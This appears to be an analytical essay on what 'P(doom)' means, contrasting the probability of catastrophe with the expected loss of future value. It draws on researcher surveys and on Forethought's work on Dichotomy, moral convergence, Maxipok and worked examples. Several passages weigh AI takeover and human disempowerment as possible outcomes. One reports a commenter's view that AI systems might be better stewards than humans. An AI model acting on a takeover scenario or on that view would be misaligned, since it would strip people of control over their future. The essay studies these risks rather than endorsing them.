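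*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a survey of a similar group from August 2020, in which 75 of 135 researchers replied. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. One of the organisers pointed out that this question was broader than either of Bensinger's, because it did not specify what had caused the catastrophe, so the figures should have been higher than his, but they were lower. Different definitions and differences in who chose to reply may each explain some of this. People may also give lower figures when they fear looking strange. One commenter had noticed that they gave lower probabilities than usual for the early arrival of powerful AI when their listeners seemed likely to find high ones off-putting.

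About 60 respondents to another survey estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34% and the median was 25%. The question combined two outcomes that people value very differently, and several respondents objected that permanent disempowerment would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if human values survived.

A small poll on the EA Forum asked people to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a future in which every group of people becomes much richer but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Only 5 to 12 people answered the questions about probability. If someone builds AI of human-level generality, their median estimates were 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without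 one. One participant gave 15% for the first and 60% for the second, and thought that even a bloodless takeover that made people much better off would be doom if it kept humans from settling space. That participant's probability of doom is therefore 75% on their own definition, but 15% on the one most respondents preferred. The poll is too small to show how people in general use the word, but it shows that people who follow the subject closely disagree about it.

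A survey of thousands of AI experts came closer to measuring a whole distribution, since it recorded how they spread their expectations over good and bad outcomes. Most thought a wide range of outcomes was possible, while some expected either extinction or bliss. However, the survey did not separate extinction from disempowerment.

None of these surveys asked the same people for both a probability of catastrophe and an expected loss. A low probability can go with a very high expected loss, and MacAskill's estimates roughly fit that pattern. Bentham's Bulldog leans the same way without giving a total. Christiano's stated averages are low, but they cover only alignment. This is too little evidence to say that AI researchers in general expect to lose far more of the future than their doom figures suggest.

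### Whether a low figure hides the loss

A post on LessWrong accuses some people of using a low P(doom) to support a much stronger claim. If "doom" means only extreme disasters, a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because AI systems might spare humanity but take nearly all of the reachable universe. A speaker could let listeners believe that the future is probably safe, then fall back on the narrow meaning when challenged. The post mentions Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put "x-risk" (existential risk) at 0% to 10% in an interview, but says it is unclear whether he meant Bostrom's definition or just extinction. Someone can also mislead in the other direction by announcing a very high P(doom) that includes moderate disempowerment, while privately thinking that extinction is only 50% likely.

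The accusation is about two probabilities. Even if Mann meant Bostrom's definition, he could still expect a large loss of future value from futures that are not bad enough to count as catastrophes.

People can leave lost future value out of an estimate without hiding it, however. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both talk openly about the value they expect survivors to waste. Other people may give a low figure because they don't think there is much else to lose. One commenter on the post believes that AI systems would probably be better stewards of the universe than humans, and so worries about doom but not about existential risk as Bostrom defines it. Another suggests that many people who took up the subject after ChatGPT appeared give less weight to the distant future than the people who first worked on it. To someone who discounts the future heavily, losing distant galaxies hardly matters,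 so the expected loss may be close to the probability of a disaster that kills people soon.

A stronger objection to calling an expected loss "doom" is that it can make people with different views appear to agree. If someone published MacAskill's 92% expected loss as his P(doom), he would appear to agree with Yudkowsky, whom Alexander's list put above 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost nothing short of a global ban on superintelligence can save us. MacAskill puts the risk from AI takeover between 1% and 40% and wants people to pursue many measures at once that each help a little. Bentham's Bulldog, who agrees with him, worries that near-certainty of death makes everything except a ban seem futile. A reader who took the 92% for a probability of death would misunderstand both what MacAskill expects and what he recommends. The mistake would also matter socially. Yudkowsky complains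 that people treat these figures like astrological signs, and one commenter adds that people with high and low figures tell others to ignore the opposite camp.

Some people want a strong word for wasting most of what humanity could achieve because, if future lives matter as much as present ones, this might be a far greater loss than any war in history. A mild phrase such as "suboptimal future" makes it sound minor. The LessWrong post's author defends a broad meaning of "existential risk" for a similar reason. When a critic replied that almost nobody worries about humanity's far-off potential in practice, the author answered that this was why people needed the reminder.

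But a reminder works only if people recognise what they are being reminded of. If most of those in the EA Forum poll did not count the permanent loss of human control as doom, ordinary listeners are unlikely to apply the word to a free and prosperous civilisation that achieves a tenth of what it could. The LessWrong post also proposes dropping "doom", and asks people to state their views on extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment separately. This would clear up most misunderstandings about which events a speaker means, but it would still leave out how much value the speaker expects to lose if none of them happens. MacAskill includes this by giving separate numbers for the chance of survival and the value of the future if humanity survives.

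## Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

The person with the invented distribution gives a combined 60% probability to two futures of middling value, the permanent dictatorship (worth 0.3) and the mediocre free future (worth 0.45). If every outcome were instead worth either almost nothing or almost as much as the best feasible future, the choice between the two readings of doom would hardly matter, because any sensible cut-off would count the same outcomes as catastrophes and the expected loss would roughly equal the probability of catastrophe.

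The futures within each group do not have to be exactly equal in value. Suppose that catastrophes leave at most 1% of the future's value, that all other futures achieve at least 90%, and that the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Futures with a catastrophe then contribute at most 0.2 percentage points of expected value, and those without one lose at most 8 points, so the expected loss is between 19.8% and 28%.

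In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which Forethought quotes in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the futures we might expect divide "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. He thought it would be less useful for deciding what to do if plausible futures were spread smoothly from bad to good.

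### What Dichotomy claims

Forethought calls this two-category picture "Dichotomy" and defines it by two claims about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. The first is that this difference has a very strongly bimodal distribution, with significant probability near zero, significant probability in a region of high value, and little in between. The second is that no action of ours can move outcomes outside these two clusters. A forecaster needs only the first claim, but the second matters to someone choosing what to do.

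Even if Dichotomy is true, the two readings give similar figures only if the high cluster lies close to the best feasible future. A 0.1% chance of a future ten times as good as that cluster would be enough to make that better future the 100% mark, and the cluster would then be worth only 10%. With a 20% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be about 92%.

Dichotomy also leaves open which cluster a particular future belongs to. If the person with the invented distribution accepted Dichotomy, they would have to revalue the dictatorship and the mediocre free future. The expected loss would fall from 56% to 20% if both were nearly as good as the best feasible future, and rise to 80% if both were nearly worthless. Different arguments for Dichotomy imply different values for the mediocre free future. Some people think a decent society will improve until it is nearly ideal, or that moral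 value has an upper limit which such a society would soon approach. Either view would make the mediocre free future much more valuable. Others think the best uses of resources are vastly better than all the rest, which would make it nearly worthless.

### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom mentioned one reason to expect futures to fall into two groups, the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get closer and closer to the best possible course. Forethought takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

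For this to happen, the civilisation has to work out what is best, want to achieve it, and be able to. Civilisations below the threshold must also drift towards almost no value, or they would fill the gap between the clusters. On a more extreme version of the view, almost every society that survives ends up in the same form, either because people discover the moral truth or because cultural evolution leaves them no alternative. That form might not be ideal, but it would be the best feasible future if nothing better could realistically happen.

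An immortal dictator who rules the whole world is a good test of this view, because the future would depend on one person's preferences. No rival could force the dictator to adopt a more competitive form of society. Forethought argues that the future could then range from the worst possible to the best possible. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If moral beliefs do motivate people, the dictator might choose never to learn what is valuable, to keep their present aims.

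In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people see quite a good chance of a near-best future even if a single person ruled the world. "finm" is the forum name of his co-author, Fin Moorhouse.

One argument for this hope starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose that a person's preferences are quasilinear, so that

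$$U = f(x) + g(y).$$

Here $x$ is what the person spends on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral goods. The function $f$ flattens out, because a tenth house adds less to the person's life than the first. The function $g$ is close to a straight line, because saving a thousandth life does as much good as saving the first.

For example, let $f(x) = \ln x$ and $g(y) = 0.001y$. Another unit of selfish spending adds about $1/x$ to the person's utility, and another unit of moral spending adds 0.001. The person therefore spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything else on moral goods. Someone with 500 units spends nothing on moral goods, while someone with a million spends 99.9% on them, although their preferences are identical. The argument is that if technology makes future people immensely rich, almost all resources will go to moral ends, even if most people care about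 morality only slightly. By the same reasoning, a dictator who owned everything would also spend almost all of it on moral ends.

Forethought replies that selfish people need not stop wanting more resources once they have a certain amount. Someone may want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, together they would want unlimited resources, though a dictator who was already the richest would not need more for this reason. Even if most resources go to moral ends, those ends may be misguided, as when a dictator builds endless temples to a favoured god.

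The example also shows that a slight difference between such preferences can have a large effect on spending. Suppose the dictator gets 0.0011 units of utility from every unit spent on temples and 0.001 from every unit spent on what is truly good. After about 909 units of selfish spending, every further unit goes to temples and none to what is truly good, although the dictator cares about the two almost equally. As wealth grows, a larger share of it goes to whichever preference levels off most slowly, which may have nothing to do with morality.

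Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, cites billionaires' giving as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The evidence is weak partly because a billionaire who reinvests a fortune can still give it away later.

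### Agreement that may not last

People might converge on moral views through argument and reflection, without a dictator. They already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and over the last few centuries much of the world has turned against slavery and in favour of democracy. AI advisers far more capable than any philosopher could correct the factual and reasoning errors that may cause much of the remaining moral disagreement.

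*Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons for doubt. Health and wealth help people achieve almost any goal, so people with quite different goals can agree on them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure diseases. But with advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in an undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

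Past moral progress may also have depended on causes that will not last. Oppressed groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens in factory farms cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain about how they are treated. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies that needed educated workers, and that need would disappear if AI did all the work.

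The essay's main argument is about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral facts, most people will probably find them strange and may not act on them even if they come to believe them. If there are no such facts, then what is best from each person's point of view is whatever that person would want after reflecting in their preferred way, and different people have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who came to accept classical utilitarianism would need to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

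The strength of this argument depends on how much agreement a near-best future requires. If a wide range of experiences were almost equally good, two utilitarians who disagreed about the details would each consider the other's ideal world nearly as good as their own. The essay assumes that the range is narrow.

A commenter called OscarD is more optimistic. As people become richer, happier and wiser, they may have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. Most of them may never care much about moral truth, but the few who do could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replies that ethics still has to compete with other leisure activities among the ultra-wealthy, and that bad ideas may spread better than good ones. OscarD grants this, but thinks a few truth-seekers would still push society in the right direction if an idea's truth had no bearing on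 how well it spread. That seems a good reason to expect improvement, but a weaker reason to expect that society will get within 10% of the best feasible future, particularly if people make permanent decisions before the truth-seekers have had much influence.

### Value with a ceiling

Dichotomy could also be true if moral value has an upper limit low enough that almost any civilisation that survived and prospered would come close to it. The only bad outcomes would then be those in which civilisation collapsed or never flourished. The limit must also be high enough that we have not nearly reached it already, or there would be little left to gain from surviving.

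A limit on the total value of the universe may make little difference in practice, so one could instead limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. In MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025), which includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that this still leaves a problem about how to combine good things with bad ones.

One approach is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately and then subtract. Suppose that $x$ units of goods add $x/(x+1)$ and $x$ units of bads subtract the same amount, with one flourishing star system as the unit. A single such system then achieves half of all possible value. A civilisation that fills the roughly $10^{22}$ stars within reach achieves almost 1, but its value falls to about 0.5 if one star's worth of its resources goes to producing suffering, and to about 0.25 if three stars' worth does. Middling values are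 easy to reach because a tiny proportion of suffering can remove most of the value.

The other approach is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to the result. This fits Dichotomy better, because any vast civilisation with a clear surplus of goods will be close to the limit. But suppose a future has a million galaxies of suffering and enough happiness elsewhere to balance it exactly, so that the whole is worth 0. Adding one flourishing star system raises its value to 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves half of what is possible.

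OscarD suggests avoiding this by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change the value of a huge population. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view of this kind, and agrees that it solves the problem. But the view does not support Dichotomy, because once the population is large enough, the value of the future depends almost entirely on average wellbeing, which can be anywhere between misery and bliss.

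### The best use of resources

The third argument concerns "valorium", Forethought's name for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, a civilisation that fills the galaxies with ordinary happy lives will achieve almost nothing compared with one that fills them with valorium. This argument does not depend on convergence or a limit.

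On this argument, the mediocre free future would lose more than 99.9% of possible value, so it would count as a catastrophe even by the strictest commonly used cut-offs. The two readings would then agree, because the probability of catastrophe would rise to match the expected loss. But the people living in such a future would not experience it as worthless. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best one can make it sound barren, even though all its joy and freedom would be real and it might be wildly better than today's world.

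In Forethought's precise version of this claim, likely uses of resources that do some good but aren't near-best must produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as near-best uses. Forethought rejects one argument for it, that almost everything people will make is worthless because almost every possible arrangement of matter is. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since carmakers reliably produce cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car.

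Evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide range of intensity, but a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

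On the other hand, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. Forethought also proposes a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is just under a thousandth of ten years, so if the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than your best so far, you should choose the three days. Most of us would probably take the ten years, or at least hesitate. But we may be unable to imagine the alternative, and human brains did not evolve to feel as much pleasure as possible.

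Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic about whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's belief that the best uses of resources are much better than most others, because their view requires a far smaller difference than a split into these two groups would. If the best use is ten times as good as the typical one, a civilisation that settles for the typical one keeps 10% of possible value. If the best use were a thousand times as good, it would keep only 0.1%. A tenfold difference therefore makes great futures hard to reach, but still allows for mediocre futures between the two groups.

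### Divided resources

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than everything else, the future need not be all or nothing. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some might produce valorium. One person might also split their resources between moral goods and private pleasures.

Suppose that a tenth of all people would use resources in the best possible way, that everyone else would use them in worthless ways, and that value is linear in resources. If a randomly chosen person becomes dictator, there is a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of a worthless one. The future is then either very good or nearly worthless, and both readings of doom give 90%. If everyone gets an equal share instead, the future is certain to have 10% of the value of the best feasible one. The expected loss is still 90%, but the probability of losing at least 99%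 of the value is zero.

Dividing resources therefore undermines the claim that the best uses are all that matter. It also undermines convergence, because some groups may never reach the threshold beyond which societies keep improving. If value has an upper limit, a small share of resources used well might be enough to get close to it, but not if other groups produce a lot of suffering, especially if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

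### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Dichotomy is true. If it is true, the future has a 20% chance of being worthless and an 80% chance of being worth 1. If it is false, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Overall, there is a 40% chance of a value between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of losing at least nine-tenths of the future's value is 15%, while the expected loss is 35%. The two readings of "doom" can therefore give different figures even for someone who doubts Dichotomy without rejecting it.

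Forethought warns that this argument is too quick because it assumes that the best future is equally good whether or not Dichotomy is true. Dichotomy might be true because the best uses of resources are extraordinarily valuable. If the best future were a thousand times better in that case, nearly all the value at stake would be in the case where Dichotomy is true. The expected loss would then be about 20% of the average value of the best future across both cases, almost the same as if Dichotomy were certain.

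Whether this is the right way to count depends on how to compare moral theories. One method assumes that a minor harm, such as a stubbed toe, is equally bad on every theory. Theories on which the best uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary ones then involve much higher stakes and dominate the average. But a theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better would matter more than one on which they are 1,000 times better, unless we were at least 100 times less confident in it. Forethought thinks such a sharp drop in confidence would be irrational when we know so little, and the same reasoning would lead from 100,000 to ten billion and beyond. The expected value of the best use might then not be finite, so Forethought suspects that this method gives too much weight to theories with extreme upsides.

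Another method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every moral theory. The earlier average of 52% over a linear and a bounded view made this assumption. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), MacAskill calls this a big mistake and says it seems natural only because of the notation. If he is right, we must specify how much is at stake on each theory before we can average percentage losses across them.

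### Why a near-best future may be hard to reach

Rejecting Dichotomy doesn't show that mediocre futures are likely, because humanity might have a continuous range of possible futures and still do very well in nearly all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that this is unlikely. They call a future "near-best" if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future and "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 50%. They think only a narrow range of futures would be mostly-great unless people made a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about.

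They admit that this isn't obvious. A 60% chance of a near-best future is worth at least $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ of the best feasible future. If a free and prosperous society is worth less than half of the best feasible future, we should prefer a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction to having that society for certain, which most people would recoil from.

They first argue that a society can lose most of its value through a flaw its members do not notice. Most people in history lived in societies that practised slavery, denied women basic rights or punished criminals with great cruelty, and even the victims often failed to see that these practices were wrong. Today people raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. The pair think this suffering might cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

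Future societies would have to settle harder questions. They might own digital minds as we own software, even though those minds deserve rights. Or they might give digital minds the vote and lose everything that is distinctively human. They might create a small number of very happy people when it would have been much better to create a vast number of moderately happy ones, or the other way round. Often there is no safe choice, because a decision that looks ideal on one theory of wellbeing may lose almost all possible value on another. The people living with that decision could still be content.

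MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model of this in *Better Futures*. They treat the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, but the product averages $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03. In this model, three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

The two readings can differ widely in this model. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th centile, has a value of about 0.64. The average future is worth about 5% of that, so the expected loss is 95%. The probability of losing at least 99.9% of the value is only about 14%, while the probability of losing at least 90% is about 86%. In most futures, therefore, civilisation keeps between a thousandth and a tenth of what it could have had. Fewer than one in a hundred futures are mostly-great.

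The result depends on the factors being independent. If a society that gets one thing right tends to get the others right too, the average product is much higher. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, the product averages one sixth, more than five times as much, although each factor's average is unchanged. Some correlation may be more realistic than independence, since honest debate and good institutions would help with all of these questions at once.

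The number of factors also matters. *Better Futures* lists more than a dozen possible moral errors and says there are probably more. One critic, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, reasons that hundreds of factors could make the average future worth $10^{-20}$ of a near-best one. In the model above, the result depends on what "near-best" means. With 200 factors, the average future is worth about $10^{-60}$ of a perfect one. But the 99.99th centile, the "best feasible" future, is worth even less, about $10^{-66}$, because a few extraordinarily lucky futures pull up the average. The average future would then be better than the "best feasible" one, and the expected loss would be hugely negative. That figure is not credible, which suggests that a long list of independent factors is a poor basis for estimating expected loss.

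Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a different objection in reply to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. If a good future requires many factors to all go right, then the future will probably be a failure even after we have improved some of them. Multiplying its value by ten might only raise it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ of the best possible. Far more value lies in worlds where greater wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead society to get things right systematically. Shulman thinks we should focus on preventing anything that would stop this from happening, such as a permanent dictatorship with whimsical aims.

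MacAskill largely agrees when there are a hundred factors, but says that with five there may still be a lot to gain from improving them. He also accepts that worlds in which people converge on the right values matter more than their probability suggests. That affects where our efforts would do the most good, but it doesn't make such worlds more likely, so a forecaster still has to include all the fragile worlds.

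### What bargaining could add

Even if most people never come to care about what is best, the few who do might be able to trade with everyone else. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people want something like the Common-sense utopia and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. If most people had the Milky Way and the small group had all the other galaxies, both sides would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if a near-best future is a narrow target, this kind of compromise is the most likely way to reach it.

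Such bargains work best when people want different things. They are much harder if everyone wants as many galaxies as possible, and great wealth and long reflection might push people towards wanting that. People who agree about what matters but disagree on the details may even have less to trade. Two groups that each want to devote the universe to worshipping their own god have little to offer each other, but either could probably make a deal with environmentalists who care mostly about Earth. The essay roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic in the right way, such people might make up one in a hundred of those who want unlimited resources. Without gains from trade, and on a linear view of value, they could then secure only about 1% of the possible value.

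Threats could make bargaining dangerous. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If those people refused and the threat were genuine, the result might be worse than if the two sides had never met. Majorities could also ban things that they have no use for but that a minority values above everything else. And if very few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right values, and so none will bargain for what those values recommend.

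In the discussion thread, Moorhouse lists several views on which the future could still go very well. Someone might trust that the people and institutions guiding the future will discover what is truly valuable. Another person might need only their own corner of the universe to go well, as long as nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. Or someone might want something that others would give up so little to provide that they could easily trade for it. He thinks these views may be harder to defend than they look but are "not totally doomed".

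MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after examining them more closely. In the post about morally motivated actors, he calls these arguments a good reason for optimism, but says he is leaving aside the risk of astronomical suffering.

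An average of 5% to 10% is consistent with mediocre futures being either likely or unlikely. Survivors could have roughly a one in thirteen chance of the best feasible future and otherwise achieve nothing, or they could be certain to achieve about a thirteenth of what is feasible. The argument that the target is narrow is consistent with both possibilities. The reasons to expect a future between the best and the worthless are that people will probably divide the universe among themselves, and that trade will give some of them part of what they want.

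## How the two readings rank the same actions

Suppose a government is choosing between several plans and cares only about the long-term future. If its advisers think of doom as the probability of catastrophe, they will recommend the plan with the lowest $P(L \ge t)$. If they think of it as the expected loss, they will recommend the plan with the lowest $E[L]$, which also has the highest expected value.

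The two readings often rank the same plan first. For example, one vaccine programme might cut the risk of human extinction by 2 percentage points and another by 1. If neither affects what kind of society survives, the first is better on both readings, whether the survivors go on to achieve 90% of what they could or only 10%. The rankings are most likely to differ when a plan also changes how good the future will be without a catastrophe.

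### Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", applies the binary reading to choices between actions. An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people who want to do good impartially, without favouring their own family, country or generation. It treats all OK outcomes alike, so a mediocre but free future is just as acceptable as the best feasible one.

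The reasoning goes back to Bostrom (2003), who considers what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains $10^{13}$ stars. If those stars could power computers that simulate human minds, humanity would forgo about $10^{38}$ lives for every century of delay. Even if only biological humans could live there, with ten billion around each star, it would forgo over ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

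Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk, rather than speeding up technology, should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though delaying space settlement also loses value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to hasten or delay settlement by more than decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time. The expected loss is about the same as from one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles space. Bostrom therefore judges that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

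He recognises that the conclusion is weaker for utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. He estimates that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. These utilitarians may also have a reason to hurry if faster progress gave people alive today a chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. They would then have to weigh deaths from old age against deaths from a rushed technology.

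Bostrom's calculation compares whether humanity settles the stars with when it does, but leaves out how well it uses them. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepts that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. He objects that many actions besides reducing existential risk could affect that potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't favour reducing the risk over those other actions. If survival is already likely, making every future century 1% better is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Maxipok would still be a good guide if Dichotomy were true, because we could then do little except shift probability from worthless futures to excellent ones.

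### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, summarise a longer case against the rule, which they make in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. The longer version includes a formula that separates two ways in which an action can help. Let $C$ be existential catastrophe and $V$ the value of the future. For any action $x$, define

$$P_x = P[\neg C \mid x], \qquad K_x = E[V \mid \neg C, x].$$

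$P_x$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if one does $x$, and $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if one does $x$ and no catastrophe happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for a baseline action $b$, which is to waste whatever time or money one has. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth about zero, the expected value of doing $x$ is $P_xK_x$. Its advantage over the baseline is therefore

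$$\Delta EV_x = P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The last step adds and subtracts $P_xK_b$. The term $(P_x - P_b)K_b$ is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The term $P_x(K_x - K_b)$ is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing the value of futures without a catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only existential impact, while someone who minimises expected loss considers the sum.

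The formula attributes slightly too much of the change in expected value to trajectory impact. Suppose an action raises both $P$ and $K$ from 0.5 to 0.6. Expected value rises by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36. The formula attributes 0.05 of this to existential impact and 0.06 to trajectory impact, although the two changes are equal. The extra 0.01 comes from both changes together. This doesn't affect how we rank actions, since the ranking depends only on the total.

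The assumption that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value matters more. The person with the invented distribution gives a 10% chance to an AI takeover that leaves a future worth 0.001. Suppose researchers could not make the takeover less likely but could influence what the AI systems want, raising the value of the future after a takeover to 0.05. The takeover would still count as a catastrophe with the cut-off at 90%, so $P$ and $K$ would stay the same and both impacts would be zero. But expected value would rise by 0.0049, as much as if the probability of catastrophe had fallen by about 0.9 percentage points. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought recommends this kind of work, finding aims for AI that would lead to a good future even if the AI disempowered humanity.

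### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi use a case called Strong World Government to show that following Maxipok can do harm. In this case, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments formed a strong world government, they would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But they would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

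If we give the surviving civilisation a value of 1 without a world government, the figures are as follows.

| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future without extinction | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of forming the world government is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. The trajectory impact is $1 \times (0.95 - 1) = -0.05$, so the total is $-0.04$. Someone following Maxipok would support the government because it removes the risk of extinction, but someone minimising expected loss would oppose it because the loss rises from 1% to 5%.

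The result does not depend on how good the future would have been. If humanity would otherwise achieve only a tenth of what is feasible, the expected value is 0.099 without the world government and 0.095 with it, so the world government is still worse. It would be better if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

The result depends on how long the damage lasts. If the authoritarian control faded after a thousand years and civilisation continued for a billion, the loss would be only about one twenty-millionth of the future's value. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would far outweigh that loss, and people using either reading would support the world government.

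### Two people with the same expected loss

The SF model contains the same trade-off. It approximates the expected value of the future as

$$EV \approx S \times F,$$

where $S$ corresponds to $P$, with a deadline of 2100, and $F$ corresponds to $K$. For small changes,

$$\Delta EV \approx F\,\Delta S + S\,\Delta F.$$

Raising $S$ by one percentage point therefore adds $F$ points of expected value, because survival is worth only what the survivors go on to achieve. Raising $F$ by one point adds $S$ points, because a better future has value only if humanity survives to have it.

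If nobody can change the chance of surviving after 2100, leaving it out doesn't affect which option is best. But a self-sufficient settlement on another planet might raise that chance a great deal while doing little for survival this century.

Nora and Tom, two invented people, both expect to lose 60% of the best feasible future's value.

| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving ($S$) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
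| Flourishing ($F$) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | 60% | 60% |
| Worth of one point of $S$ | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Worth of one point of $F$ | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

Suppose a donor can pay for a project that raises $S$ by one point or an equally expensive one that raises $F$ by one point. Nora would recommend raising $S$, and Tom would recommend raising $F$. They disagree even more if each project instead removes a tenth of the relevant shortfall, the kind of comparison Forethought prefers. Nora thinks removing a tenth of the risk of catastrophe would gain $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ points, and removing a tenth of the value survivors fail to achieve would gain $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ point. Tom thinks the first would gain 1 point and the second 4.

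They could also disagree about a treaty that raises $S$ by 10 points but lowers $F$ by 8 points. Nora's expected value would rise from 0.4 to $0.6 \times 0.72 = 0.432$, so she would support the treaty. Tom's would fall to $0.9 \times 0.42 = 0.378$, so he would oppose it. By Nora's estimates, the treaty increases the chance of survival by a fifth and reduces the value of surviving by a tenth. By Tom's estimates, it increases the chance by an eighth but reduces the value by about a sixth.

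Their shared figure of 60% therefore isn't enough to decide what to do, and neither is a probability of catastrophe. Someone who agreed with Nora that catastrophe was 50% likely, but thought survivors would achieve only 20% of what they could, would rather raise $F$ than $S$. If catastrophes leave nothing of value, the expected loss and the probability of catastrophe together determine $F$, since $F = (1 - E[L])/(1 - p)$. For Nora, this is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

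### When a high expected loss makes survival less valuable

A person who estimates a higher expected loss can have less reason to prevent extinction, if the loss comes from a low $F$. MacAskill's illustrative estimates put $F$ at 10% and the expected loss at 92%, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by only 0.1 points. For someone who gives survival the same chance but puts $F$ at 90%, the expected loss is 28%, and the same change reduces it by 0.9 points. If $F$ were negative, raising $S$ would do harm, so Forethought assumes that $F$ is positive.

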